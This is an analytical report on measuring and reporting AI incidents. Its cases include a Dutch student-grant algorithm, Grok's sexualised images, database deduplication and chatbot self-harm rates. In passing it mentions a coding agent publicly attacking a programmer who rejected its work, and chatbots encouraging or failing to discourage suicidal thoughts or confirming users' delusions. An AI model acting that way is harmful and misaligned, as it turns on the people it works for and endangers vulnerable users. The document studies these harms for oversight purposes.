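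DUO began using the algorithm in 2012, according to the minister's written answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. Journalists at NOS op 3 and Investico brought it to light about 11 years later, in June 2023, and the government had DUO stop using it at once. In early 2024, after an inquiry by the accounting firm PwC, the minister told the Tweede Kamer that the checks had involved indirect discrimination and apologised on behalf of the cabinet.

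Computable reported that the Dutch data protection authority also found the use of the algorithm discriminatory and therefore unlawful. According to DataGuidance, the authority found that DUO had based the criteria on "experience and common sense" without objective justification, and had selected and checked about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022. That figure includes students whom DUO would have selected even under a fair system.

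Even the date of discovery is debatable. One member told the Tweede Kamer that outside inspectors had noted a bias as early as 2013. If so, they noticed the problem ten years before the government acted on it.

A student could not have recognised the discrimination from a single home visit, because the pattern appears only when somebody compares groups. Legal deadlines don't solve this problem. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to report only once it has found a likely causal link, and a provider that never compares groups may never find one.

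Ministerie van OCW's *Kabinetsreactie onderzoek naar controleproces uitwonendenbeurs*, the government's response to the inquiry, describes the system as fixed rules that did not learn from data or use AI. DUO's algorithm would therefore fall outside a strict definition of an AI incident. The case is still a useful guide because a machine-learning model could produce the same pattern and be harder to investigate than DUO's algorithm, which used three written criteria.

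Late discovery can also leave the start and end of a harm unclear. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families. The date officials introduced the algorithm is uncertain, and the end of the harm is just as hard to date because many of the children went into foster care.

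### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues tested how well a set of reporting criteria would catch different kinds of AI incident. They drew up eight criteria, based on AI laws and on rules from fields such as public health and finance. The criteria ask, in order:

1. Was AI a cause?
2. Does an existing exemption apply, for example for military systems?
3. Is it one of the dangers on their short list, such as the theft of a model's weights, that call for immediate escalation even without confirmed harm?
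4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and has it reached Level 4 (severe) or Level 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

Incidents that need international coordination are escalated, those that need only shared information or other support lead to an alert, and the rest are discarded.

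| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored espionage with Claude Code | Escalate |
| Sexualised images made with Grok | Escalate |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate |
| A coding agent's public attack on a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Alleged ricin plot in India, with AI's role unconfirmed | Discard |
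| Israeli military systems for identifying targets | Discard, as military |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a future school shooter | Discard, as AI did not cause the shooting |
| Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate |
| Russian-linked websites that planted propaganda in AI training data | Escalate |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear cause, such as the espionage campaign. The Grok and chatbot cases were much harder to score. Gomez and colleagues rated each category of harm separately, and both cases reached Level 3 in several categories but went no higher in any. The scale's descriptions of severe harm did not fit distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity, which were the main harms. The scale also had no way to combine categories, so a case with several Level 3 harms was rated no higher than a case with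 one.

This makes the test's own results hard to explain, because criterion 5 requires Level 4 and both cases were escalated anyway. Gomez and colleagues explain that criterion 4 let them group the individual harms and judge the total. They rated a single Grok image at Level 2 or 3 and the millions together at Level 4 or 5. This judgement is sensible, but it did not come from the written scale, and a stricter assessor could have reached a different outcome.

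They blame four design patterns in current rules for missed harm:

- **Waiting for confirmed harm.** As with California's rule on stolen weights, the duty to report may begin too late to prevent the worst harm.
- **Assessing each incident alone.** California's SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding up related ones. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to combine IT incidents that share a root cause.
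- **Using thresholds that are hard to apply.** A developer cannot easily tell from its own data whether it has breached a duty that protects fundamental rights. California's thresholds for a catastrophe are clear, but they would miss a breach that caused psychological harm among 10,000 users. DORA's thresholds include more moderate ones, such as 100,000 affected clients or a cost of €100,000.
- **Looking for separate events.** A worldwide standing condition meets the criteria for cross-border harm every day. A rule must therefore either trigger constantly, which makes it useless, or ignore the condition.

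Ten incidents are a small sample, and other assessors might have scored them differently. Gomez and colleagues also assessed the incidents against their own criteria, so their conclusions about EU and Californian law rest on their reading of the legal texts. But the texts largely support those conclusions, especially the conclusion that Californian law does not count small harms together.

### Alarms for an abnormal change

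For standing conditions, Gomez and colleagues propose *tolerance-based monitoring*, an idea they take from finance. A bank always loses some money to fraud, so it does not treat each loss as an emergency. It compares its losses with a baseline and raises the alarm when they exceed a limit set in advance. For AI, they suggest three steps:

1. Agree on what to count. OpenAI's signs of psychosis and Anthropic's disempowerment potential overlap, but they are different measures.
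2. Measure it continuously. The published figures come from one-off studies.
3. Set a baseline and decide what change requires a report. It could be a sudden spike, a sustained rise or the crossing of a fixed limit for one kind of harm.

Suppose the share of users who show signs of suicidal planning normally stays near 0.15%, and the reporting limit is 0.18%. After an update, the share rises to 0.20% and stays there for three weeks. The developer would have to report the change. With 800 million users, the increase would be 400,000 more people a week. The rise would not prove that the update was responsible, since the mix of users might have changed, but investigators would know when to start looking.

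An alarm could have tracked the share of Grok images that showed people in minimal clothing. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that the share was 53% in a sample from around the turn of the year. By 13–14 January it was below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), which suggests that X had added safeguards. An alarm set at 20% would probably have gone off before Oh made her count.

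But Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit images than X allowed. Monitoring only X would have shown an improvement even if users had moved to Grok's site or app. The problem also had no clear end. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes material that stayed on Grok's website until someone inquired about it.

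An alarm based on change can miss harm whose rate was unacceptable from the start. DUO's algorithm disadvantaged the same students from the beginning, so there may have been no abnormal change to detect. A fixed limit on the harm itself is therefore at least as important. The Bank of England already requires financial firms to set a similar limit by defining the point at which a disruption to their services becomes intolerable.

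Changes in measurement can also look like changes in harm. OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be comparable with its past ones. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations users had rated, but they could not tell whether the models, the users or the users' rating habits had changed. A developer that improves its detector should run the old one alongside it for a while, to see how much of any change in the figures comes from the new detector.

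Developers hold nearly all the data this method needs. Hospitals and coroners may know what happened to a patient, but they usually don't know what a chatbot wrote. Gomez and colleagues expect that developers will have to pool their data to produce reliable baselines. As of April 2026, they knew of no AI framework that used this kind of alarm.

### Finding a harmed group in individual reports

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a method better suited to cases like DUO's. It uses a database where people report bad experiences with one particular system, and it tests whether the reports come disproportionately from some group. The steps are:

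1. List the groups to check, such as every combination of sex and age band.
2. Find each group's share of all the people who dealt with the system.
3. Choose how over-represented a group must be among the reports to cause concern. This factor is called β (beta).
4. Update the evidence for every group each time a report arrives.
5. Flag a group when the evidence that it exceeds β is strong enough.

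A group can be over-represented because the system harms it more often or because its members report more readily. The two effects multiply:

*over-representation among reports = relative risk of harm × relative tendency to report*

A group's tendency to report is its number of reports per actual harm, divided by the average. Suppose students with a non-European background received a fifth of DUO's grants but made half of the complaints about its checks. They would be over-represented by a factor of 2.5. If they made at most 1.25 times as many complaints per harm as the average student, their risk of harm would be at least 2.5 ÷ 1.25, or twice the average.

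Checking the evidence after every report makes a false alarm more likely. To limit this risk, one of the tests that Dai and colleagues use involves an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and, with each new report, bets that the group is over-represented by more than β. The odds give the gambler no expected profit if the group is not over-represented by that much. With 29 groups and a 10% limit on the chance of ever flagging any group wrongly, the test flags a group once the gambler has $290, which is 29 divided by 0.1.

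Dai and colleagues tried the method on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. With β set at 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Later research confirmed that young men were at higher risk. However, the researchers already knew which side effect to examine. In early 2021, somebody would first have had to pick myocarditis out from everything else people were reporting.

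They also simulated complaints from mortgage applicants whom three large American lenders had rejected in 2019. This problem was harder because there were 115 groups, with smaller differences between them. In one version, applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to complain. With β at 1.2, the betting test needed 638 reports on average, and the first group it flagged was 1.7 times as likely as average to be refused a loan despite a healthy level of debt. With β at 1.8, it needed about 16,400 reports. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a low β and raising it.

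The two remedies need different data, which different organisations hold:

| Data | What it is for | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| The rate of warning signs over time | Alarms for abnormal change | The developer |
| Medical and other outcomes | Checking whether a warning sign led to harm | Health services, coroners and courts |
| Reports from people who believe a system harmed them | The test for a harmed group | A regulator or whoever runs the database |
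| Each group's share of the people who dealt with the system | The test for a harmed group | The deployer or a statistics office |
| How readily each group reports harm | Interpreting that test | Often nobody |

The last row shows the method's main weakness. The test may miss harm to a group that distrusts the authorities and rarely complains, no matter how badly the system treats them. It also cannot detect harm that falls equally on every group, or harm that people do not recognise, so it would do little for users who are pleased with a chatbot that confirms their delusions.

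DUO did not need to wait for complaints. It knew which students it had selected, and the Dutch statistics office has since published the backgrounds of grant recipients for several years from 2014. Matching the two datasets could have exposed the disparity years before the journalists did. Any organisation that uses software to choose whom to investigate should make this comparison routinely.

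## Deciding what counts as one incident

In early 2026, X users posted huge numbers of sexualised images from Grok on the site. The AI Incident Database (AIID) recorded them all as one incident, while the OECD's monitor made at least 19 entries about them in six weeks. Counting each image separately would give a total in the millions.

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1329* dates the episode from 25 December 2025 and has 29 reports. The OECD monitor's 19 entries run from *AI Chatbot Grok Generates Sexually Abusive and Offensive Content, Prompting Public Outcry* (2026), dated 2 January, to *Grok AI Generates Harmful Deepfakes, Prompting Investigations and Institutional Withdrawals* (2026), dated 10 February. By mid-August, five more entries had followed about lawsuits and regulators.

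| What counts as one | Total for the Grok images |
|---|---|
| The whole episode | 1 |
| A news development, as the monitor recorded it | At least 19 by 10 February, and 24 by mid-August |
| A person shown in the images | Unknown |
| A sexualised image | About 1.8 million to 3 million |

Counting people and counting videos can give very different totals. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Mr. Deepfakes, a forum for fake sexual videos, had 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, an average of about 11 per person.

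A developer that wants to know why Grok's safeguards failed can treat the wave as one failure, but a charity that helps victims needs to know how many there are. Totals become misleading when someone adds up or compares records that use different units.

### The AIID's rules

Atherton and McGregor's handbook tells editors to count events rather than news stories. If a new article describes an event already in the database, the editor attaches it to the existing record. Later lawsuits, recalls, fines and apologies normally go there too. Incident 1329 therefore includes the California attorney general's investigation and a lawsuit by Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children. It also includes a July 2026 report on British MP Jess Asato's case against Grok's developer, xAI.

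The same failure can also happen again to somebody else. Atherton and McGregor call the new event a *variant* if it involves the same AI system, similar causes and similar harm. The AIID groups variants under the first reported incident instead of listing them separately, so they do not add to the database's incident count.

Suppose forty patients bleed after the medicines chatbot gives them the same wrong answer. The first case would get a record, and the other 39 would normally be variants of it. If a rival company's chatbot gave the same advice, an editor would open a new incident because the system was different. The editor could then link the two incidents as related. A fatal stomach bleed might also need its own record, because it is hard to class a death and a nosebleed as similar harms.

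The AIID's editors can give a repeated failure its own record if merging would hide something important, such as a different location or official response. This is sensible, but it means its incident total depends partly on what the editors think people will want to look up.

A coordinated campaign can be one incident if the same people used the same tools for the same purpose. An event within the campaign can also have its own record if sources document it independently and a separate record would be useful. The handbook warns editors not to create records merely to cover every post, image or target.

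The editors treated the Grok users' images in much the same way, although those users were not a coordinated group. On 7 January a US immigration agent shot and killed Renée Good in Minneapolis, and X users asked Grok to show her in a bikini. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1385* covers those images, and an editor describes them in a note as part of Incident 1329. AI Incident Database's *Report 6887* shows that the editors attached the same article to both records.

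Anyone who adds up the AIID's records therefore counts the images of Good twice. The images also fall into two risk categories, because the database automatically classifies Incident 1329 under toxic content and Incident 1385 under "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation".

St. Clair's case also seems to meet the test for a separate record, because she is an identifiable victim and her lawsuit is a distinct consequence. But Incident 1329 doesn't link to one. The handbook allows either choice, so two careful editors could produce different totals from the same events.

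The editors did list a later misuse of Grok separately, as *Incident 1511* in the AI Incident Database. After the US Department of Justice released its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, X users asked Grok to "unblur" the faces of children and women that the department had hidden. The investigative group Bellingcat reviewed 31 such requests.

### How the OECD's monitor groups stories

The monitor groups stories automatically. According to OECD's methodology page, software compares the summary of each new event with those of existing entries and picks out the ten most similar. A language model then checks whether the new event belongs with any of them, and if it doesn't, the monitor creates a new entry.

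The monitor collects further articles about an event for only four days, a period meant to cover the peak of the news coverage. The OECD warns that later articles are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". For example, the monitor has two entries about Indonesia blocking Grok. OECD's *Indonesia Blocks Grok AI Over Harmful Deepfake Content* (2026) is dated 7 January, and OECD's *Indonesia Blocks Grok AI Over Deepfake Sexual Content Concerns* (2026) is dated 27 January.

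Comparing summaries should catch some late articles, but it works poorly when a story develops. The monitor writes each summary when it adds the entry, so a January summary does not mention later events. By March, Baltimore was suing xAI under consumer protection law, and the OECD monitor gave the suit a separate entry, *Baltimore Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Deepfake Harms* (2026). In June, it also gave Asato's case a separate entry, *UK Lawmaker Sues xAI Over Grok-Generated Deepfake Images* (2026), whereas the AIID added her case to its existing record.

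The four-day limit cannot explain every duplicate. On 23 January the monitor made two entries about the same estimate of 3 million images. One was the OECD entry that wrongly described them all as non-consensual, and the other was OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026). Their summaries are so alike that the comparison should have identified them as duplicates.

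Some later stories about Grok do deserve a new record. In OECD's *Grok AI Used to Generate Explicit Images of Minor* (2026), a Wyoming woman alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 explicit images from a childhood photo. His alleged conduct is separate from the wave of Grok images on X, so a single entry for her case is reasonable. But the next day the monitor covered much the same lawsuit again in OECD's *Lawsuit Against xAI Over Grok AI's Role in Generating Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), which also mentions three teenagers.

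The monitor can also combine events that the AIID keeps apart. Its entry of 10 February covers both the sexualised images and the attempts to unblur photos of abuse survivors. One OECD entry in November covered more than 2,500 AI-generated or manipulated items from Brazil's elections, including over 1,100 deepfakes. The number of entries is therefore an unreliable measure of the number of harmful events.

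The AIID's editors match reports to incidents by hand. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,805 reports about 815 incidents, or nearly five reports per incident. In one of its examples, a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent. One headline said 54 workers had needed treatment, and another said 24 had gone to hospital. Someone who compared only those numbers could easily have recorded the accident as two incidents.

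Matching by hand is slow. The AIID added 108 incidents in the three months to the end of January 2026, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). The monitor adds 30 entries a day, so it reaches that number in less than four days. Russo and colleagues propose a compromise in which software ranks existing incidents by similarity to a new report and an editor makes the final choice. The software ranked incidents much better when it compared full descriptions as well as titles.

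### Merging three databases into 9,001 incidents

Allmendinger and colleagues had to remove duplicates when they combined the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. They followed the AIID in counting one harmful event or continuous episode as one incident, along with any later lawsuits and investigations. They used the AIID's records as of 1 September 2026 and the other two databases' records as of 8 September. Allmendinger and colleagues describe five main steps:

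1. Join records that share an AIID number or a link to the same article.
2. Screen the monitor's remaining events for actual harm to which AI contributed.
3. Collect records with similar wording and dates within 45 days of each other.
4. Have a language model divide each collection into separate incidents.
5. Recheck possible matches that step 4 could not join, such as two records that the AIID or AIAAIC had listed separately. If the model calls a pair the same, run the check twice more and go with the majority.

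The researchers told the model to keep records apart when it was unsure, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident". That was a good choice for their study, since they needed to examine each incident individually, but it probably makes the total too high. Researchers who mainly want the total could calculate it twice, once with the doubtful records merged and once with them separate, and publish both results as a range.

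Of the 9,001 incidents on the final list, 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC combined, and 6,129 came from the monitor. If a monitor entry matched an incident in one of the other databases, the researchers counted it under that database. The 6,129 are therefore the incidents that appeared only in the monitor, which covered more than that in total.

The 45-day limit may have left some duplicates. The AIID usually dates an incident by when it happened, while the monitor uses the date of the news report. In the merged data, where both dates were known, a database's date came a median of 117 days after the harm began. Two databases can therefore date the same late-discovered harm months apart. The researchers would still have merged the two records if they shared an article, but otherwise they might have counted the harm twice. Asato's lawsuit could have become a separate incident this way,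 despite the rule that lawsuits belong with the original event.

Once the researchers had their list, Claude Opus 5.5 labelled every incident and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 independently labelled a 10% sample. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two coders agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. Opus scored 0.92 against a human coder on 100 incidents. The two models' agreement with each other varied over three runs:

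| Label | Kappa between the two models |
|---|---|
| Type of risk | 0.88–0.90 |
| Provider | 0.86–0.92 |
| Who or what suffered the harm | 0.76–0.83 |
| Whether the harm arose in the system, in its use or in wider society | 0.73–0.80 |
| Deployer | 0.66–0.84 |

These scores are good, and the comparison with humans is the most reassuring because two models from the same developer may share mistakes. But all the scores are for labels on incidents the researchers had already separated. They do not show whether the grouping was right, which matters more for the total of 9,001.

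### Why the totals differ

By 27 November 2026 the monitor listed about 19,438 incidents and hazards, more than three times the 6,129 incidents it contributed to the merged list. This gap does not mean that two-thirds of its entries are duplicates or mistakes.

Part of the difference is a matter of dates. The monitor kept growing for 80 days after the researchers took their copy. At 30 entries a day, it would have added about 2,400, so it probably held about 17,000 in early September. The merged list also starts in 2016 and leaves out anything earlier. That leaves roughly 11,000 entries to explain, and there are several possible reasons:

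- The monitor's total includes hazards, which the researchers excluded.
- Some entries matched incidents in the AIID or AIAAIC, so the researchers counted them there.
- Some entries were duplicates of others in the monitor.
- The monitor had labelled some events as incidents although no harm had occurred or AI had played no part.
- The screening may have wrongly removed some real incidents.

Hazards could account for most of the difference. They made up 11 of the 20 newest entries on 27 November, and the same share of 17,000 would be about 9,400. But twenty entries from two days are a very small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random, the true share could plausibly be from a third to three-quarters, or about 5,700 to 12,750 hazards. Hazards could therefore account for as little as half the difference or for more than all of it.

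Allmendinger and colleagues do not say how many monitor entries they screened out or merged, so readers cannot tell from the published totals how often the monitor duplicates events. Researchers could find out by checking a random sample of a few hundred entries by hand.

Some of the 6,129 incidents found only in the monitor are probably duplicates that the cautious grouping left in. So although they make up 68% of the 9,001 incidents, the totals also do not prove that the AIID and AIAAIC miss two-thirds of publicly reported incidents. But even if a third of the 6,129 were duplicates, the monitor would have contributed about 4,100 incidents that the other two databases lacked.

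### What companies report themselves

News coverage is the main source for all three databases, so Allmendinger and colleagues also checked what companies disclose. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must tell investors about important risks, including those from AI. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had a company's filings from both before and after the event. The companies reported 33 of those incidents in their filings, or 1.7%.

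The bear repellent accident was not among the 33. It put 24 workers in hospital, but Amazon's annual reports before and after it did not mention any harm from AI. Without news coverage, a database editor relying on those reports would not have known about the accident.

This low rate does not prove that companies hid incidents. SEC rules require them to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and an accident that injures dozens of people may barely affect the value of a company as large as Amazon. A company may also have reported an incident to a regulator or on its own website.

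The rate also excludes most of the merged list, because 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents involved no company registered with the SEC. OpenAI was outside the sample, even though the researchers linked it to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, Google's owner. An unregistered company may still disclose an incident in other ways, as OpenAI did when it publicly described the Hugging Face attack.

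The 1.7% figure suggests that company filings will rarely reveal an incident that journalists miss. It does not measure how many incidents are missing from the databases, because the researchers started with incidents already in them.

A better estimate would come from checking how many of the incidents that companies disclosed themselves are in the databases. If the databases had 60 out of 100, they would be missing 40% of that group. They would probably be missing a larger share of the incidents that companies kept quiet about, since a company's announcement makes news coverage more likely.

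## Whether rising counts mean rising risk

Both main databases have grown quickly. The AI Incident Database (AIID) recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a 55% rise, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. In August 2025, Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* put the OECD monitor's average for that year at about 330 incident reports a month. The monthly count reached 435 in January 2026, but the six-month average was then only 326, according to HaystackID's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps*.

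The monitor's totals suggest a faster pace since then. Its site listed about 14,783 incidents and hazards in the OECD's May 2026 version and 17,629 in mid-September, an increase of nearly 680 a month. But these totals include hazards, which the earlier monthly figures may not, so the pace has not necessarily doubled.

A count can rise because AI has become more dangerous to use, because more people use it, or because news outlets report more of the harm it does.

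### The three factors in a count

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a raw count of incidents mixes these explanations together. Their argument amounts to a rough formula:

*recorded incidents ≈ exposure × harm rate × chance that a harm is recorded*

Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, such as conversations or miles driven, and the harm rate is the amount of harm per opportunity. Suppose the medicines chatbot has three times as many conversations in its second year, its maker halves its harm rate, and journalists become twice as likely to report an injury.

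| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked (exposure) | 10 million | 30 million |
| Injuries per question (harm rate) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Actual injuries | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Chance that an injury is recorded | 1% | 2% |
| **Recorded incidents** | **10** | **30** |

The count triples even though each question is half as risky as before. The chatbot also injures 500 more people than in the first year, so anyone who took the count as a sign of growing harm would be right. But they would greatly overestimate the growth and might wrongly conclude that the chatbot had got worse.

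The number of records can also fall while the number of victims rises, because journalists may stop covering a type of harm once it is familiar.

### Why the share of AI news is not a harm rate

The OECD publishes a second trend, which seems to contradict the first. The monitor's front page, OECD's *AIM*, states that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have "actually gone down as a share of all AI news". In a January 2026 conference talk, OECD (2026) described the share as stable rather than falling, while the absolute number of incidents rose.

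The share corrects for one possible distortion, growth in news coverage. If newspapers ran three times as many stories about every aspect of AI, the number of reported incidents would triple and the share would stay the same. But the share would also stay the same if the use of AI, the harm it does and the news about it all tripled together.

The share of AI news events that are incidents depends on how much other AI news there is, so it is not a harm rate. Suppose 100 of 2,000 AI news events in one month are incidents, and a year later 300 of 7,500 are. The share has fallen from 5% to 4%, but the reason could be a wave of stories about AI companies selling stock, which doesn't affect anyone's safety. To calculate a harm rate, we would need the number of people, conversations or decisions that AI systems affected, and news coverage is a very poor guide to those numbers.

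The OECD has become more careful about what it claims to measure. In February 2026, the front page of its monitor, *AIM*, described it as covering incidents and hazards "from public sources". By September, the page described it as covering "media discourse". OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) also limits its claims to media coverage. It sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and describes whether each theme's share of the coverage is increasing, intermittent or declining. A theme's share may decline even while its number of victims grows.

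### How collection changes the totals

How likely the AIID is to record a harm also depends on what its editors and contributors look for. According to Atherton, the database added 109 incidents between February and April 2026 and 148 between May and July, 36% more. But Atherton attributes some of the new records to a backlog of older reports and a deliberate search of local news in Kosovo.

That search began with manipulated videos around Kosovo's election and then worked backwards in time. It produced at least 15 of the 148 records. Without them, the rise would have been about 22%. The batch also includes a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021, which is not evidence of whether AI became more dangerous in 2026. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

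Measured growth in incidents also depends on the starting year. RockCyber's *AI Incident and Benchmark Trends* cites an analysis that attributes a dip in the AIID's 2022 intake to limits on collection rather than a real decline in incidents. If that is right, any growth measured from 2022 starts from an artificially low base. Booth's *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026) reports an eightfold rise since 2022 in incidents where people used AI maliciously, but part of that rise could come from more complete collection after 2022.

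### Chatbots and self-harm: a worked case

Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating exposure and harm separately, from whatever sources exist, and treating the counts in incident databases only as a minimum. They begin with a question that specifies the subject, the opportunity for harm, the harmful event and the period. Their main example concerns conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask in how many of these conversations the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or acts, or failed to discourage them, in 2024 and in 2025.

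The question is about the number of conversations rather than people, and a bad response counts as harm even if the user ignores it. Under the OECD's definitions, many of these responses would be hazards, like the medicines chatbot's wrong answer to the man who never took the pills.

No company or agency publishes the number of such conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues build it up in steps:

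1. **Estimate ChatGPT's weekly users.** The figures are 140 million in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025, with straight lines drawn between them.
2. **Keep the American ones,** about 18%.
3. **Scale up to all chatbots.** ChatGPT had about 75% of web traffic to the main AI platforms at the start and 60% at the end. This gives about 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
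4. **Find the relevant conversations.** They apply OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users with signs of possible suicidal planning. The result is about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
5. **Estimate how many went badly.** From OpenAI's published comparisons of its models, they infer that 60% of responses were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after GPT-5 came out, and 8% from October, after an update.

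| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Bad responses (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Bad responses per conversation (harm rate) | 0.60 | 0.33 | Down by about 45% |

So chatbots became considerably safer per conversation, but so many more people used them that the number of bad responses still rose.

Mengesha and colleagues turn such results into one of four labels:

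| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm rate rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm rate falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

If either trend is flat or too uncertain, the case is *unclassifiable*. The chatbot case is classified as mitigating, with a probability of 58.6%, compared with 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

These probabilities come from a simulation. Mengesha and colleagues judge that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. For harm, this means a 95% chance that the true number lies between half and double the estimate. They repeatedly draw random values within these limits and record the direction of each trend. By their formulas, the harm rate falls in about 82% of the draws and rises in about 14%. They then move much of the probability to "unclassifiable" to penalize disagreement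 between draws.

### How far to trust the result

The most obvious weakness is the use of OpenAI's figures for every chatbot. Google had published nothing comparable for Gemini, and companion apps such as Character.AI attract teenagers and tend to agree with their users. But this affects the direction of the trend less than one might expect. Suppose ChatGPT had two-thirds of the relevant conversations in 2025, and the other chatbots did not improve. The overall rate would still fall from 60% to about 42%, with about 5 million bad responses instead of 4 million. Even if the other chatbots had responded badly every time, the rate would still fall, to about 56%.

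The rate would have stayed level only if other chatbots had started much better than ChatGPT and then become much worse. If they held a quarter of the conversations in 2024 and responded badly in 20% of them, they would have had to respond badly in more than 80% in 2025, which seems unlikely. Even if the average improved, some groups may not have benefited. For example, a teenager using a companion app may have been in as much danger in December 2025 as two years earlier.

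A more serious problem is that the fall in the rate depends almost entirely on OpenAI's comparisons of its own models. Mengesha and colleagues calculated the number of bad responses by multiplying the number of conversations by the share that went badly, so dividing by the number of conversations gives that share again. The 0.15% cancels out, and the user numbers affect only how much weight each month of 2025 gets.

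The comparisons only weakly support these estimates. OpenAI gave some of the results only as charts or relative changes. The results also cover "challenging" conversations, so they probably overstate how often ordinary ones went wrong. OpenAI published nothing for the models before GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, so the 60% for early 2024 is an assumption. Models also tend to respond worse as a conversation gets longer, and many of the deaths that led to lawsuits followed thousands of messages. The totals of 2.4 million and 4 million could therefore be far too high. The improvement is more credible, because the later models did better on the same kind of conversation.

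The simulation does not capture this because it treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, although Mengesha and colleagues derived one from the other. If OpenAI's results are right, the fall in the rate is more certain than 58.6% suggests, but adding more random draws cannot test whether those results are right.

Comparing whole years also hides what happened within 2025. On the same inputs, estimated bad responses peaked at roughly 145,000 a week in July and fell to about 29,000 a week by December, slightly below the level of January 2024. The annual totals suggest that harm was still growing, but the weekly estimates imply that it had dropped by about four-fifths in five months. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a spike and reversal within a period, and here that limitation changes the practical conclusion.

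### The same question in the databases

Mengesha and colleagues also had a language model search the AIID for records that matched their question and estimate how many harms each described. They searched the OECD's monitor too, then removed duplicates and general stories by hand.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID: matching records | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| AIID: harms described in them | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | At least 5,000 times |
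| OECD: matching entries | 8 | 77 | Nearly 10 times |
| OECD: harms after cleaning | 1 | 4 | 4 times |
| Estimate from usage data | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |

Two of the AIID's 12 records for 2025 accounted for nearly all of its very large increase. One concerned OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other was a study of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote various harms. Neither described a particular victim. Three more records were safety tests in which researchers themselves provoked the bad responses, and only six records described individual people.

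Mengesha and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that all the measures rise. That agreement is weak confirmation, because the first lawsuits against OpenAI over suicides came in 2025 and would have increased coverage even if the number of bad responses had fallen. The measures also range from 4 to 110,025 for a single year, which shows how little a database can contribute when the harm is common and mostly private.

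### Better data: robotaxis

The method works much better for self-driving cars. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, requires companies to report certain crashes, so the count does not depend on what journalists choose to cover. The agency received 537 relevant crash reports in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The distance driven grew from about 57 million miles to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. Mengesha and colleagues put the chance that this case is mitigating at 91%.

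The 2025 mileage is estimated by scaling up figures from Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. The conclusion holds even at the less favourable share of 68%, which would mean the industry drove about 137 million miles and had about 7.5 crashes per million miles. Most of the reports concern property damage rather than injuries, and the comparison leaves out crashes that human drivers would have had on the same trips.

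### Why attacks and scams came out unclassifiable

Mengesha and colleagues could not classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies. The best source, an annual report by the telecoms company Verizon, shows breaches at large financial organisations falling from 117 to 50 from one year to the next, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The size of the victim was unknown in most cases, so the fall may be noise. The data also do not distinguish attacks that used AI from those that didn't. Exposure is unknown too, because attackers don't announce their attempts and companies seldom report failed ones.

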